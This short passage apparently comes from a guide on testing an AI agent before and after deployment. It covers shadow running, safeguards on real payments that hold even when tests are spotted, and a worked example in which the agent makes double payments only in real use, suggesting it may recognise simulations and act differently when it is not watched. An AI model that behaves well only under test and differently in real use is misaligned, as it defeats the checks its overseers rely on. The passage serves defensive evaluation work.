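Shadow running gives the partner fewer clues that it is being simulated because the inputs are live, but the partner may notice that its actions have no effect. Measures that apply to real payments, such as a spending limit at the bank or a block on second payments, work even if the partner recognises every test. The preparer needs them most for harms it can't simulate convincingly.

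The preparer should also keep testing its assumption after the new version starts work. Suppose the partner made no double payments in 1,000 simulated timeouts but three in its first 100 real ones. If it behaved the same way in both, the chance of all three falling among the real timeouts would be less than 1 in 1,000. Vishwarupe and colleagues point out that such a difference can matter whatever its cause. The partner may have recognised the simulation, or the imitation bank may have been too simple, but in either case the preparer can no longer rely on the clean result.
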